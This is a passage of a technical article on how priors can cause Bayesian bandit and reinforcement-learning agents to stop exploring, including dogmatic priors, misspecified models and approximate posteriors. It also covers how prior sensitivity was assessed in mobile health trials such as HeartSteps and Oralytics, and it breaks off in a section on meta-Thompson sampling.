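Economists usually assume that an agent discounts the future, so a reward s rounds from now counts γ^s times as much as one today, where γ is slightly below 1. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applies this to a seller who can charge one of a few prices and does not know how often customers will buy at each. It shows that a seller who maximises expected discounted profit may never find out which price is best, an outcome called incomplete learning.

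The argument is simplest when the agent already knows one reward, as in *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020). Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives either 1 or 0, and its probability of giving 1 is either 0.8 or 0.2.

1. Taking A teaches the agent nothing. If A is the best choice under its current beliefs, the agent will hold the same beliefs next round and face the same problem, so it will take A again, and so on for ever.

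2. There is a belief at which A is the best choice. Discounting puts a ceiling on what the agent could gain from discovering that B is good. If B is unlikely enough to be good, the expected gain is smaller than the expected cost of testing it.

3. Even if B is good, a run of zeros can push the agent down to that belief, and such a run has positive probability.

With γ = 0.9, testing B is worthwhile only while the agent assigns at least 16% probability to the higher success rate. If it starts at 50%, it stops testing B once it has seen two more zeros than ones. The table shows how often this happens when B is the better option.

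| Discount factor γ | Excess of zeros at which the agent abandons B | Chance of abandoning B when B is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.1% |

The agent's prior in this example may be correct, and no other strategy has a higher expected discounted reward. A wrong prior raises the risk of missing a good B. If the agent starts with only a 10% belief that B is good, it never tries B when γ = 0.9, and its chance of abandoning a good B rises from 1.6% to 6% when γ = 0.99.

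The risk is lower when the learner discounts future rewards less, and it can disappear without discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) calls it a myth that the Gittins index rule, which is optimal for discounted problems with unrelated actions, always leads to incomplete learning. Kelly showed in 1981 that the undiscounted form of the rule learns completely.

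The first step of the argument applies to any rule that picks its action from the current beliefs alone, without randomness. It therefore doesn't cover an upper confidence bound rule with a log(t) bonus, which also depends on the round number, or Thompson sampling, which is random.

### A belief that the agent never tests

When actions change the agent's later situation, one bad trial can lose all future reward, rather than just one round's reward as in a bandit problem. An agent that believes this could happen may never explore, however patient it is.

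Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected discounted reward over all environments a computer could simulate. Its prior gives each environment a positive probability, and gives more to those with shorter programs. Program length depends on the programming language, so there are many such priors. The choice hardly matters for predicting a sequence, because changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

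The main example is the dogmatic prior. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its discounted average reward. The construction starts with any computable policy π, however poor, and any ordinary prior over environments, then adds one more environment, the trap. As long as the agent follows π, the trap produces observations and rewards with the probabilities the ordinary prior predicts. From the first deviation onwards, every reward is zero. The new prior weights the trap and the ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number.

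While the agent follows π, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so the probability of the trap stays at 1/(1 + ε). Deviating earns nothing if the trap is real and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). Following π is therefore better whenever its expected value under the ordinary prior is more than ε. With ε = 0.1, the agent is 91% sure of the trap and expects at most about 0.09 from deviating, so it keeps following π even if it expects π to earn only 0.1 out of a possible 1.

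A less extreme prior can have the same effect. Suppose A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.8, but the agent suspects that taking B even once would permanently reduce every reward to zero. Avoiding B is optimal if the agent gives this more than a 37.5% probability, because B's expected reward per step is then less than 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The discount factor does not change this threshold, because greater patience raises both the value of finding a better option and the loss from a trap.

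Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Under this prior, the environment scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so the agent expects the same rewards whatever it does. Its behaviour therefore depends only on how it breaks ties. They call the programming language behind this prior unnatural, because its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime.

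The dogmatic prior is contrived too, since a designer would have to build it around a chosen policy. But real environments contain irreversible actions, and a reasonable prior should allow for them.

### What Thompson sampling recovers

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) responds to this result with a different rule. The agent draws one environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment over an effective horizon long enough to contain nearly all of the discounted reward, and then draws again. With γ = 0.99, a horizon that contains 99% of the discounted reward is 459 rounds. The rule lengthens the horizon over time so that the share of discounted reward beyond it shrinks to zero.

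The expected gap between the best achievable value and the agent's own value provably goes to zero if the agent's list of candidate environments is countable (finite or infinite) and contains the true environment.

The proof relies on the general fact that when Bayesian hypotheses keep a lasting share of the posterior, their predictions converge for the actions the agent takes. An agent that maximises expected reward may try very little, so its surviving hypotheses can still make different predictions about everything else. Thompson sampling regularly follows the best policy under each surviving hypothesis, so the hypotheses' predictions must converge for all of these policies. Any policy the agent draws is therefore close to optimal.

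When the agent is 91% sure that B leads to a trap but B is harmless, Thompson sampling draws the harmless environment about once in eleven draws. The agent follows each draw for 459 rounds, so it spends about 4,600 rounds on A before it tries B and discovers its mistake.

This form of optimality is weaker than it sounds in two ways. Leike and colleagues prove convergence in mean, so the probability that the agent is doing badly at a given time goes to zero as time passes, but occasional bad periods may continue indefinitely. The result also compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. If the trap is real, Thompson sampling is certain to trigger it eventually, since B is safe in one draw in eleven. After that, every policy earns zero, so the agent counts as optimal.

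Regret counts the loss from falling into a trap, so to prove that regret grows more slowly than T, Leike and colleagues also assume that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes, along with minor conditions on the discounting. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that exploration can lead into traps with no way out, and that it is generally unclear how an agent should weigh this danger against the possible gain.

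### Priors that look neutral

A designer with no strong opinion about the rewards may choose a standard uninformative prior. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* (Honda and Takemura, 2013) shows that this choice can fail badly when the agent knows neither the mean reward nor the noise variance of each action. The paper studies Thompson sampling with priors that are flat in the mean and differ only in how they treat the noise standard deviation σ.

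| Noise scale on which the prior is flat | Usual name | Initial trials of each action | Long-run regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ² | Uniform | 5 | Lowest possible rate |
| σ | Uniform | 4 | Lowest possible rate |
| log σ | Reference prior | 3 | Above the lowest rate in some problems |
| 1/σ | Jeffreys prior | 2 | Can grow as a power of T |

The slowest possible growth in regret over T rounds is a multiple of log T. For one inferior action with a gap of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, it is about 4.5 log T, or 41 over 10,000 rounds. Every prior in the table is flat on some scale, so flatness alone does not make a prior neutral.

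Unlucky early rewards cause the failures. Suppose the agent knows that A gives a reward of 0.5, but doesn't know that B's rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Under the Jeffreys prior, the agent begins with two trials of B. If they give 0.01 and −0.01, it concludes that B's mean is close to 0 and that its rewards hardly vary. The probability that the agent's next draw of B's mean from the posterior exceeds 0.5 is then about 1 in 10,000. For an agent that had a flat prior on the mean and knew the true noise level, this probability would be 24%. If the two rewards are 0.001 and −0.001, the Jeffreys agent's probability falls to one in a million.

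Honda and Takemura's formula for the posterior can be used to estimate average regret. Let δ be the difference between the first two rewards. When both are low and δ is small, the expected wait before the agent tries B again is proportional to 1/δ². The probability that the two rewards are within δ of each other is proportional to δ. The wait therefore exceeds T in a share of runs proportional to 1/√T, and each of those runs loses an amount proportional to T, so average regret grows at least as fast as √T. The agent returns to B in every run that continues long enough, but the average wait over all runs is infinite.

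Under the prior that is flat in σ², the agent starts with five trials, and the chance that all five rewards fall within a narrow range δ is proportional to δ⁴. The wait is still proportional to 1/δ², so very long waits are too rare to matter. Starting with five trials would not be enough to fix the Jeffreys prior, because it puts more weight on low noise. The wait would then be proportional to 1/δ⁵, and average regret would still grow at least as fast as T^(1/5).

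Most runs never have this problem. Honda and Takemura point out that the high average loss comes from enormous losses that occur with fairly small probability, and they expect these priors to do well by a standard that tolerates rare failures. A designer who tests such an agent in a few dozen simulations could easily miss the problem.

*The Choice of Noninformative Priors for Thompson Sampling in Multiparameter Bandit Models* (2023) later found the same ranking in a simulation with six Gaussian actions, where the uniform prior had the lowest regret under ordinary Thompson sampling. A modified sampling rule greatly improved the reference prior's results. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling with Noninformative Priors for Pareto Bandits* (2023) connects the trouble to a long-known weakness of the Jeffreys prior, which behaves badly when a model contains nuisance parameters. These are quantities,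 like σ here, that the agent has to estimate in order to learn something else. Jeffreys himself recommended other priors for such cases.

### When no hypothesis is correct

A misspecified model causes a different kind of permanent error, because no θ describes the data correctly and so no prior over θ can be right. If the data did not depend on the agent's actions, its beliefs would settle on the best-fitting hypothesis, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. Because a learning agent's actions affect its data, the best fit can depend on which actions it took.

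Dai (2025), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyses Thompson sampling with a finite list of hypotheses that leaves out the truth. Some hypotheses fit worse than a particular rival under every action, by at least a fixed margin. Dai proves that their total posterior probability shrinks exponentially, whatever the agent does. The agent's beliefs may never settle among the remaining hypotheses, which Dai calls the pseudo-truth set.

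In one of Dai's simulations, the agent assumed that reward was a quadratic function of its action, but the true function had a dip around the peak. After 20,000 rounds, the most probable parameters still differed from run to run. Average regret per round stayed bounded, which he considers fairly robust, but total regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) give a full classification for two actions and two models in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, a revised version of that work. The outcome depends on which action each model recommends and on which model fits each action's rewards better.

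| Case | Which model the data favour | Long-run result under Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Both models recommend the same action, so only its data count | The agent always takes that action, even if it is the worse one |
| Self-confirming | Each action's data favour the model that recommends it | Beliefs settle on one model, partly by chance |
| Uniform dominance | Both actions' data favour the same model | Beliefs settle on that model |
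| Self-defeating | Each action's data favour the model that recommends the other action | Beliefs fluctuate for ever, and the agent keeps taking both actions |

Dai and colleagues list the long-run average regret under uniform dominance as zero. This requires the better-fitting model to rank the better action higher, but a model can predict both actions' rewards more accurately than its rival and still rank them in the wrong order.

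#### A self-confirming example

Suppose A truly pays 0.5 on average and B pays 0.8, with a noise variance of 1. The agent considers two models.

| | Mean reward of A | Mean reward of B | Recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.8 | B |
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | A |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | B |

For Gaussian rewards with a variance of 1, a trial changes the log odds of model 1 against model 2 by an average of half the difference between the models' squared errors. A trial of A raises the log odds by

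½[(0.5 − 0.1)² − (0.5 − 0.6)²] = 0.075,

and a trial of B lowers them by

½[(0.8 − 0.2)² − (0.8 − 0.7)²] = 0.175.

The more the agent believes model 1, the more often it takes A, and A's rewards strengthen that belief. The same happens with model 2 and B. Dai and colleagues prove that in this case the agent's belief ends up at one extreme or the other, each with positive probability. Treating the log odds as a continuous random walk gives approximate figures for this example.

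| Prior probability of model 1 | Chance of settling on A for ever |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 90% | 69% |

An agent that settles on A loses 0.3 in every round from then on. The prior therefore has a permanent effect, even though it gives both models a positive probability and the agent uses Thompson sampling. If model 2 were exactly true, each trial of either action would lower the log odds of model 1 by 0.125 on average, and the agent would always settle on B.

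The agent that settles on A sees rewards that average 0.5, although its model predicts 0.6. An observer could notice this mismatch, but Bayes' rule only compares the two models, and model 2 fits the rewards worse because it predicts 0.1.

#### A self-defeating example

Dai and colleagues illustrate the self-defeating case with a shop that underestimates how strongly customers react to price. Suppose true daily sales, in hundreds of units, are 3.75 minus the price. The shop believes that sales fall by only 0.5 each time the price rises by 1, and it is unsure whether sales at a price of zero would be 3 or 2. The best price is 3 under the high-demand model and 2 under the low-demand model.

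At a price of 3, the high-demand model predicts sales of 1.5 a day and the low-demand model predicts 0.5. Actual sales are 0.75, closer to the low-demand model. At a price of 2, the models predict 2 and 1, and actual sales are 1.75, closer to the high-demand model. The evidence at each price therefore favours charging the other price. In the long run the shop charges each price half the time, although the lower price brings in 3.5 a day and the higher one only 2.25.

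Such endless switching is less likely with many models. Dai and colleagues consider evidence that points in random directions and favours no model. With M models, the probability that the average evidence balances at some belief that gives every model some probability is 2^(1−M), or about 0.2% for ten models. Usually the agent discards models until only one or a few remain.

### When the agent only approximates its posterior

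Even with a good prior and a correct model, an agent can stop exploring because it cannot compute its posterior exactly. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) show that Thompson sampling can fail, with regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the error in the posterior stays below an arbitrarily small constant in every round.

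The kind of failure depends on how the designer measures the error. KL divergence is not symmetric, and many approximation methods keep the divergence of the approximation from the posterior small. This divergence can be small even when the approximation leaves out an unlikely possibility. Suppose the agent knows A's reward and believes there is a 10% chance that B is better. An approximation that drops this possibility has a divergence of only log(1/0.9), or about 0.105. The agent then always takes A, learns nothing about B, and can make the same small error in every later round.

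The divergence in the other direction, of the posterior from the approximation, can be small despite the opposite fault. Suppose an agent is practically certain that B is better but uses an approximation that gives A a 10% probability. The error is again about 0.105, and the agent keeps taking the worse action in a tenth of rounds forever. Phan and colleagues construct these approximations to prove that failure is possible, and they stress that a method with an equally large error may still do well.

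Forced exploration can repair the first fault. The agent takes a random action with a probability that shrinks towards zero but has an infinite sum over all rounds. If the probability is 1/t in round t, for example, the agent takes about seven random actions in the first thousand rounds. With these trials, the exact posterior concentrates on the best action. An approximation that still gave much probability to another action would diverge greatly from the posterior, so a constant limit on the divergence rules it out. Phan and colleagues prove that regret then grows more slowly than T, even if the limit is large. Forced exploration does not help with the second fault, where the agent already explores too much.

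Their simulations are consistent with this. In one simulation, two actions had average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, but the prior put them at 0.1 and 0.9, reversing their order. Either shrinking the posterior standard deviations to 0.3 times their correct size or widening them to 4.5 times increased regret over 100 rounds. Forced exploration reduced regret with the narrow posterior but not with the wide one. It also helped an ensemble of five models on a problem with 50 actions.

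Phan and colleagues separated the choice of actions from the collection of data to find out which caused the harm. The methods that explored too little did much better with data gathered by exact Thompson sampling. On the problem with 50 actions, exact sampling did about as badly as the approximations when it used their data. The harm therefore came mainly from the missing observations.

The repair depends on a correct model. In the self-confirming example, an agent that has settled on model 1 can take B in 10% of rounds and still grow more confident in model 1, because the evidence from A outweighs the evidence from B. It would have to take B in more than 30% of rounds for the evidence to favour model 2.

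## Testing how much the prior matters

A designer who doubts a prior can test how much it matters with a prior sensitivity analysis, which means varying the prior over a stated range and reporting how the conclusions or decisions change. The range is part of the result because readers need it to evaluate the claim. They can dispute a claim that B is the better option under every prior mean between 0 and 0.4, but they can't easily assess a statement that the prior made no difference.

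### Ways to vary a prior

The agent in the earlier example knows that A gives a reward of 0.5, and its prior on B's reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. When the noise variance is 1, this prior has the same weight as 25 observations.

Robust Bayesian statistics often replaces the single prior with a set of priors. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) defines the result as the lowest and highest posterior values of a quantity across the set. Suppose B's rewards average exactly 1, and the designer allows prior means for B from 0 to 0.4 and standard deviations from 0.2 to 0.5.

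| Rewards seen from B | Lowest estimate of B | Highest estimate of B | Action with the higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | A under every prior |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.83 | Depends on the prior |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.98 | B under every prior |

In the first row the priors agree only because the designer left out every prior that favours B. A wider set would avoid this, but a set can also be too wide. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) contrasts small sets, which a few numbers can describe (such as Gaussians with a range of means and variances), with large sets, which fix only a few features of the prior and leave the rest free. Bounds over the small sets can be stable, while the large sets lead to what the paper calls brittleness.

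Another method keeps a base prior π0 and mixes in a small amount of another distribution, q. *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence* (Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang, 2019) compares two ways to do this. The ε-contaminated class contains the priors (1 − ε)π0 + εq, where q is any distribution from a chosen family. These priors all lie within total variation distance ε of π0, so the earlier worst-case bounds apply. The geometric class contains priors proportional to π0^(1−ε)q^ε. The two classes can give very different answers, as they do here when ε = 0.05 and q has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

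| Prior on B | Chance that Thompson sampling tries B in round 1 | Estimate of B after 25 rewards averaging 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base prior | 0.006 | 0.50 |
| 5% contamination | 0.021 | 0.88 |
| 5% geometric mixing | 0.007 | 0.51 |

After 25 rewards averaging 1, the weight on q rises from 5% to 82%, because that average is about 89 times more likely under q than under the base prior. Geometric mixing instead produces a single Gaussian prior worth 23.8 observations, compared with 25 for the base prior, so the estimate hardly changes. A designer who tested only the geometric class would conclude that the estimate was insensitive to the prior.

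*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) tests sensitivity by raising the prior to a power α close to 1. For a Gaussian, this divides the variance by α. With α = 1.25, the prior on B counts as about 31 observations, and the estimate after 25 rewards averaging 1 falls from 0.50 to 0.44. Raising the likelihood to a power has roughly the effect of adding or removing data, so a designer can compare the effect of changing the prior's strength with that of changing the amount of data. The paper warns that a model may pass this test and still be sensitive to other changes. For example, power-scaling a Gaussian doesn't change its mean, so the test can miss sensitivity to a shift in μ0.

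### The local sensitivity of a Gaussian estimate

A derivative measures the effect of a very small change in the prior. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017) defines local sensitivity as the derivative of a posterior average with respect to a hyperparameter, which is a number that sets the prior, such as an entry of μ0. In the linear-Gaussian setting the derivative follows directly from the Gaussian update. For a fixed set of actions and rewards, μ0 enters the formula for μ_t only through the term Σ_tΣ0⁻¹μ0, so

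∂μ_t/∂μ0 = Σ_t Σ0⁻¹,

the posterior covariance times the prior precision. For one parameter with a prior worth k observations, the posterior variance is σ²/(k + n) and the prior precision is k/σ², so the product is k/(k + n).

The estimate also depends on k. Its derivative with respect to k is n(m − ȳ)/(k + n)², where m is the prior mean and ȳ is the average reward. The table uses k = 25, m = 0 and ȳ = 1.

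| Observations n | Sensitivity to the prior mean | Change in the estimate when μ0 rises by 0.1 | Change per extra observation of prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.010 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.0064 |

Before any data arrive, the estimate changes one for one with the prior mean and does not depend on the prior's weight. In the general formula, a small change dΣ0 in the prior covariance moves the estimate by Σ_tΣ0⁻¹ dΣ0 Σ0⁻¹(μ_t − μ0), which is zero while μ_t equals μ0. Yet the prior variance matters most at this stage, because it determines whether Thompson sampling tries B. Designers should therefore compute how sensitive both the estimates and the choice probabilities are to the prior.

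When the posterior has no closed form, as with choices between two options, we can estimate the derivative from existing posterior draws, because it equals the posterior covariance between the quantity of interest and the derivative of the log-prior. For the Gaussian prior, the derivative of the log-prior with respect to μ0 is Σ0⁻¹(θ − μ0), and its covariance with θ is again Σ_tΣ0⁻¹. *Prior Sensitivity Analysis without Model Re-fit* (2024) also uses existing draws to assess larger changes in the prior. It takes 1,000 draws from the posterior under the base prior and uses them to measure how far that posterior is from the one another prior would produce.

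### Logged data and whole runs

All these calculations treat the data as given. An analyst can apply them to a learning agent's log, because the probability of each past choice cancels out of Bayes' rule. The result shows what someone with a different prior should believe after seeing this log, but not which data an agent with that prior would have gathered.

If the agent runs Thompson sampling for 100 rounds with the base prior on B, there is a 54% chance that it never tries B. An analyst who recomputes the posterior from the log of such a run with a prior standard deviation of 1 still estimates B at 0, and A still looks better. But an agent that started with this wider prior would first try B in about the third round.

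The chance of never trying B in 100 rounds is very sensitive to the prior standard deviation. The chance is 54% when the standard deviation is 0.2, almost 100% when it is 0.1, and about one in 70,000 when it is 0.4. B's true reward doesn't affect these figures.

If the log records the probability of each action, the analyst can try to reweight the data to estimate how an agent with a different prior would have performed. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) notes that this kind of analysis becomes unstable when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Long runs also make it unstable, because the weights of the individual actions multiply. If the agent took an action with probability 0.3 and would have taken it with probability 0.6 under the other prior, twenty such actions give the run a weight of about a million, and a few runs dominate the estimate.

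Recomputing from the log is enough when the first data are collected under fixed probabilities. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm for an app-based mHealth intervention* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of a phone app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. For the first two months, the app sends a notification with 80% probability whenever a participant arrives at a grocery shop or restaurant. The algorithm updates the participant's sending rule at two months and again at four. A different prior could have changed the data from the second two months, but not from the first two.

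### A protocol for simulated runs

To compare the data that different priors would gather, the designer has to simulate the whole loop of choosing, observing and updating.

1. **Candidate priors.** Include the intended prior, versions with the mean one and two standard deviations higher and lower, versions with the standard deviations halved and doubled, and one without any assumed correlations.

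2. **Prior predictive check.** Draw θ from each candidate, simulate rewards from it, and ask whether rewards like these could occur. This can reveal a mistake in units or in the noise variance before any agent runs.

3. **Simulated truths.** Draw some from the intended prior to measure average performance. Then add unfavourable ones by hand: the best action lies three prior standard deviations above its mean, the action the prior favours is harmful, no action beats the default, or an effect fades over time.

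4. **Runs.** Pair every candidate prior with every truth and repeat each pair many times. Use the same random numbers for each prior where possible, so that luck accounts for less of the difference between them.

5. **Outcomes.** Record the average regret and its upper tail, the round in which the agent first tries the best action, and the share of runs that get stuck. "Stuck" needs a definition in advance, such as taking the best action in fewer than a tenth of the rounds in the final quarter.

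The designer needs many repetitions to see rare failures reliably. If 1% of runs get stuck, there is a 61% chance that a batch of 50 contains none of them, but only a 0.7% chance for a batch of 500. These rare runs can account for most of the average regret, as in the earlier example with the Jeffreys prior.

The designer can repeat the predictive check after the agent has collected data. Under the base prior, the average of 25 rewards from B should be within about 0.28 of zero in two cases out of three. An average of 1 is 3.5 standard deviations from zero, a clear sign that the prior and data conflict. However, the designer can't run this check if the agent never tries B.

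### How HeartSteps chose its prior

Several mobile health trials have used online Bayesian regression to decide when a phone should prompt its owner to adopt a healthier habit. The agent in these trials has little time to recover from a bad prior, because it makes only a few decisions a day for each person, who may stop using the app.

HeartSteps is an app that encourages people to walk. Five times a day, its algorithm decides whether to send an activity suggestion, and the reward is the logarithm of the person's step count over the next 30 minutes. Liao and colleagues built the prior for the second version from a study of the first, in which the app sent suggestions at random with probability 0.3 to 37 inactive adults over 42 days. They fitted one regression to everyone's data and a separate one to each person's, then used a rule to set the prior for each feature.

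| Evidence from the first version | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant effect | The estimate from everyone's data | The spread of the individual estimates |
| No significant effect | 0 | Half the spread of the individual estimates |
| No data (how much the person uses the app) | 0 | The average for the other features |

They also estimated the noise variance from this study and kept it fixed.

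Halving the standard deviation quadruples the prior's weight. Liao and colleagues wanted non-significant features to have little influence on the algorithm unless a participant's own data strongly supported them. This keeps the algorithm stable, but a study of 37 people can easily miss a real effect, and the rule then gives a heavy weight to a prior centered on the wrong value. For significant features, the prior is probably too wide instead, because each individual estimate contains sampling noise and the spread of the estimates therefore overstates how much people differ.

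The algorithm sent a suggestion with a probability of at least 10% and withheld it with a probability of at least 20%, whatever the prior. Over the 450 decision times of the 90-day study, someone who was always available would get at least 45 suggestions on average. A pessimistic prior could therefore make the algorithm miss many opportunities but could not stop it from learning.

Before launch, Liao and colleagues divided the 37 people into three groups. They used two groups to build the prior and choose the other settings, simulated the algorithm on people modelled on the third, and then rotated the groups. They extended each person's 42 days to 90 by repeating days at random, and ran each simulation 96 times. The algorithm produced more reward than ordinary Thompson sampling for 29 of the 37 people, with an average gain of about 30 over the whole study, or 0.07 per decision on the logarithmic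 scale.

This tests the method of building a prior, using people whose data did not contribute to it. It does not compare priors, since both algorithms used priors built the same way. The simulated truths also made the test fairly easy, because everyone in a test group responded to suggestions according to the same regression coefficients and differed only in circumstances and noise.

The first results came from eight pilot participants. After the app began sending suggestions, seven of them walked more in the half hour after each decision time than they had in a first week without it. The average increase was 125 steps. There was no comparison group, so the novelty of the app or a change of season could explain part of the increase.

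For one pilot participant, the data came to outweigh the prior. The estimated effect of a suggestion started above zero and later fell below it, but the algorithm still sent suggestions with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Liao and colleagues thought this was probably too often for someone who did not respond, and set out to revise the algorithm.

### How much the Oralytics prior weighed

Oralytics is designed to improve tooth-brushing. Twice a day, its algorithm decides whether to send a prompt before the person usually brushes, and a sensor in the toothbrush measures the brushing that follows. As *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* explains, the designers began with data from ROBAS 2, an earlier study that tracked the brushing of 32 people for 28 days. Participants in ROBAS 2 received no messages, so the data could inform a prior on ordinary brushing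 but not on the effect of a prompt. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) therefore set the prior standard deviation of the prompt's effect to the average of those for the other features, which were unrelated to prompts.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that a pilot with ten participants followed in spring 2023. The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 people, who each took part for 70 days. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the main trial's prior under the heading "Oralytics Pilot". The noise variance was 3,878, a standard deviation of about 62 seconds of brushing. The last column below shows this variance divided by the prior variance.

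| What the effect of a prompt may depend on | Prior mean, seconds | Prior standard deviation, seconds | Observations the prior counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening instead of morning | 0 | 12 | 27 |
| Brushing over the past week | 0 | 33 | 3.6 |
| Prompts over the past week | 0 | 35 | 3.2 |
| Opened the app the day before | 53 | 56 | 1.2 |
| Constant part of the effect | 0 | 17 | 13 |

The priors carry more weight than they appear to, because each decision provides less information than a full observation. The algorithm learns a prompt's effect by comparing outcomes when it sends the prompt with outcomes when it doesn't. Decisions are most informative when it sends the prompt half the time, and even then each is worth only a quarter of an observation. The prior on the evening effect therefore weighs as much as 108 evenings of data, while each participant contributed only 70.

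If the other parameters are treated as known, the local sensitivity formula gives the prior mean at least 61% of the weight in the evening estimate after one person's entire trial. Trella and colleagues avoided this by pooling everyone's data into a single model, updated weekly. With the 72 participants whose data survived an engineering fault, the weight falls to about 2% by the end. It was much higher at the start, because five people need two weeks to supply as many evenings as one person does in 70 days.

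A prior predictive check shows that the model was crude. For a morning when the person had not opened the app the day before and the other features were in the middle of their ranges, the prior and noise together predict a reward of 73 seconds with a standard deviation of about 104, and so a negative reward about 24% of the time. The reward includes an adjustment for the later effects of prompts, but brushing cannot last less than zero seconds. In the trial, the brushing measure was exactly zero at 48% of decision times and averaged about 131 seconds at the rest, a pattern that no Gaussian fits. Changing the prior would not fix this, because the assumed noise distribution has the wrong shape.

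Simulations before launch favoured pooling data across participants over learning separately for each person. Trella and colleagues repeated the comparison after the trial with simulated participants fitted to the trial data. Over 500 simulated trials, average brushing was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without, with a standard error of about 0.05 for each. Pooling sharply reduced the prior's influence but changed average brushing by only 0.3 seconds. This small difference is reassuring, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the prior, because pooling also stops the algorithm from adapting to individuals.

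The simulator also did not allow prompts to have negative effects, because its designers considered it nonsensical that a prompt could make someone brush less. They had so little data per person that they fitted each simulated participant using a Gaussian penalty centred on zero, which acts as a prior. A thorough sensitivity analysis would vary that prior as well as the agent's.

Gonzalez and colleagues put less earlier knowledge into their prior for LowSalt4Life 2. They chose a weakly informative default, which rules out only extreme values, so that the algorithm would run without supervision. The algorithm's reward is whether the person opens the app within 30 minutes, and a participant may have only two to four decision times a week. With so few yes-or-no outcomes, some feature may predict all of them perfectly by chance. The prior keeps the estimates finite when this happens, and it shrinks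 complicated interactions between features more than simple effects.

### What one deployed run can show about its prior

A clinical trial limits what designers can correct after launch. Trella and colleagues had to register the algorithm in advance and avoid changing it, so that other scientists could tell what the participants had received. If they found that a prior was bad, they would have to wait until the next trial to correct it.

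Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, examined data from 91 HeartSteps users to see whether the algorithm had really learned. It learned separately for each person, starting from the same prior. For 17 of the 63 people with enough data, its forecasts favoured sending a suggestion at least 90% of the time. To test whether chance could explain this, Ghosh and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times with suggestions that had no effect. None of the simulated trials produced 17 or more such people. The simulated agents started from the same prior as the real trial, so an optimistic prior mean alone can't explain the result.

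False pessimism, however, was common in the simulated trials, where suggestions did neither good nor harm. Each had more than one person for whom the forecasts almost always weighed against sending a suggestion, compared with only one person in the real trial.

The same method gave a less clear answer about app use, the feature without earlier data. Ghosh and colleagues had expected app use to change how people respond, but it appeared to matter for only 4 of 43 people, fewer than in simulations where it had no influence. App use may be unimportant, or one person may not be able to supply enough data to move the estimate away from the prior, which was centred on zero. The simulations cannot show which explanation is right because they kept the prior fixed.

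In Oralytics, the data contradicted the prior in at least one situation. The prior mean implied that a prompt would add 53 seconds if the person had opened the app the day before. This gave about an 82% probability that a prompt would help on a morning after a week of nearly ideal brushing and fairly frequent prompts. By the end of the trial, the algorithm had learned that prompts were ineffective in that situation, and 500 simulated trials without any such effect indicated that the pattern was not due to chance. In another situation, a morning after poor brushing, the apparent benefit of prompts was consistent with chance.

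Trials with comparison groups evaluate the algorithm as a whole, so a good result could hide a prior that slowed it down. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* analysed 7,711 people. In the first month, people who received messages chosen by a learning algorithm averaged 6,282 steps a day, compared with 6,050 to 6,061 in the groups that received random messages, fixed messages or neither. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar design with adaptive, random and control groups.

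To test the prior itself, researchers would have to randomly assign people to algorithms that differ only in their priors. HeartSteps could have randomized individual participants this way, because each had a separate learner. Oralytics pooled its data across participants, so its 79 participants amount to a single run of learning. Comparing priors in that design would require several separate groups of participants for each prior.

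## Learning the prior, and guarding against a bad one

The designers of HeartSteps built their prior from the records of 37 earlier users. An agent that meets many users one after another can learn a prior as it goes. Researchers call each user a task, and each task has its own reward parameters θ, drawn from a common distribution that the agent does not know at first. The agent estimates that distribution from early tasks and uses the estimate as its prior for later ones. This is a form of meta-learning.

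### A distribution over priors

*Meta-Thompson Sampling* (Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film service whose designer believes that most users strongly prefer one class of films but does not know which. Its method, MetaTS, starts from a meta-prior, a probability distribution over possible priors. The agent takes three steps in each task.

1. It draws one prior from its current distribution over priors.

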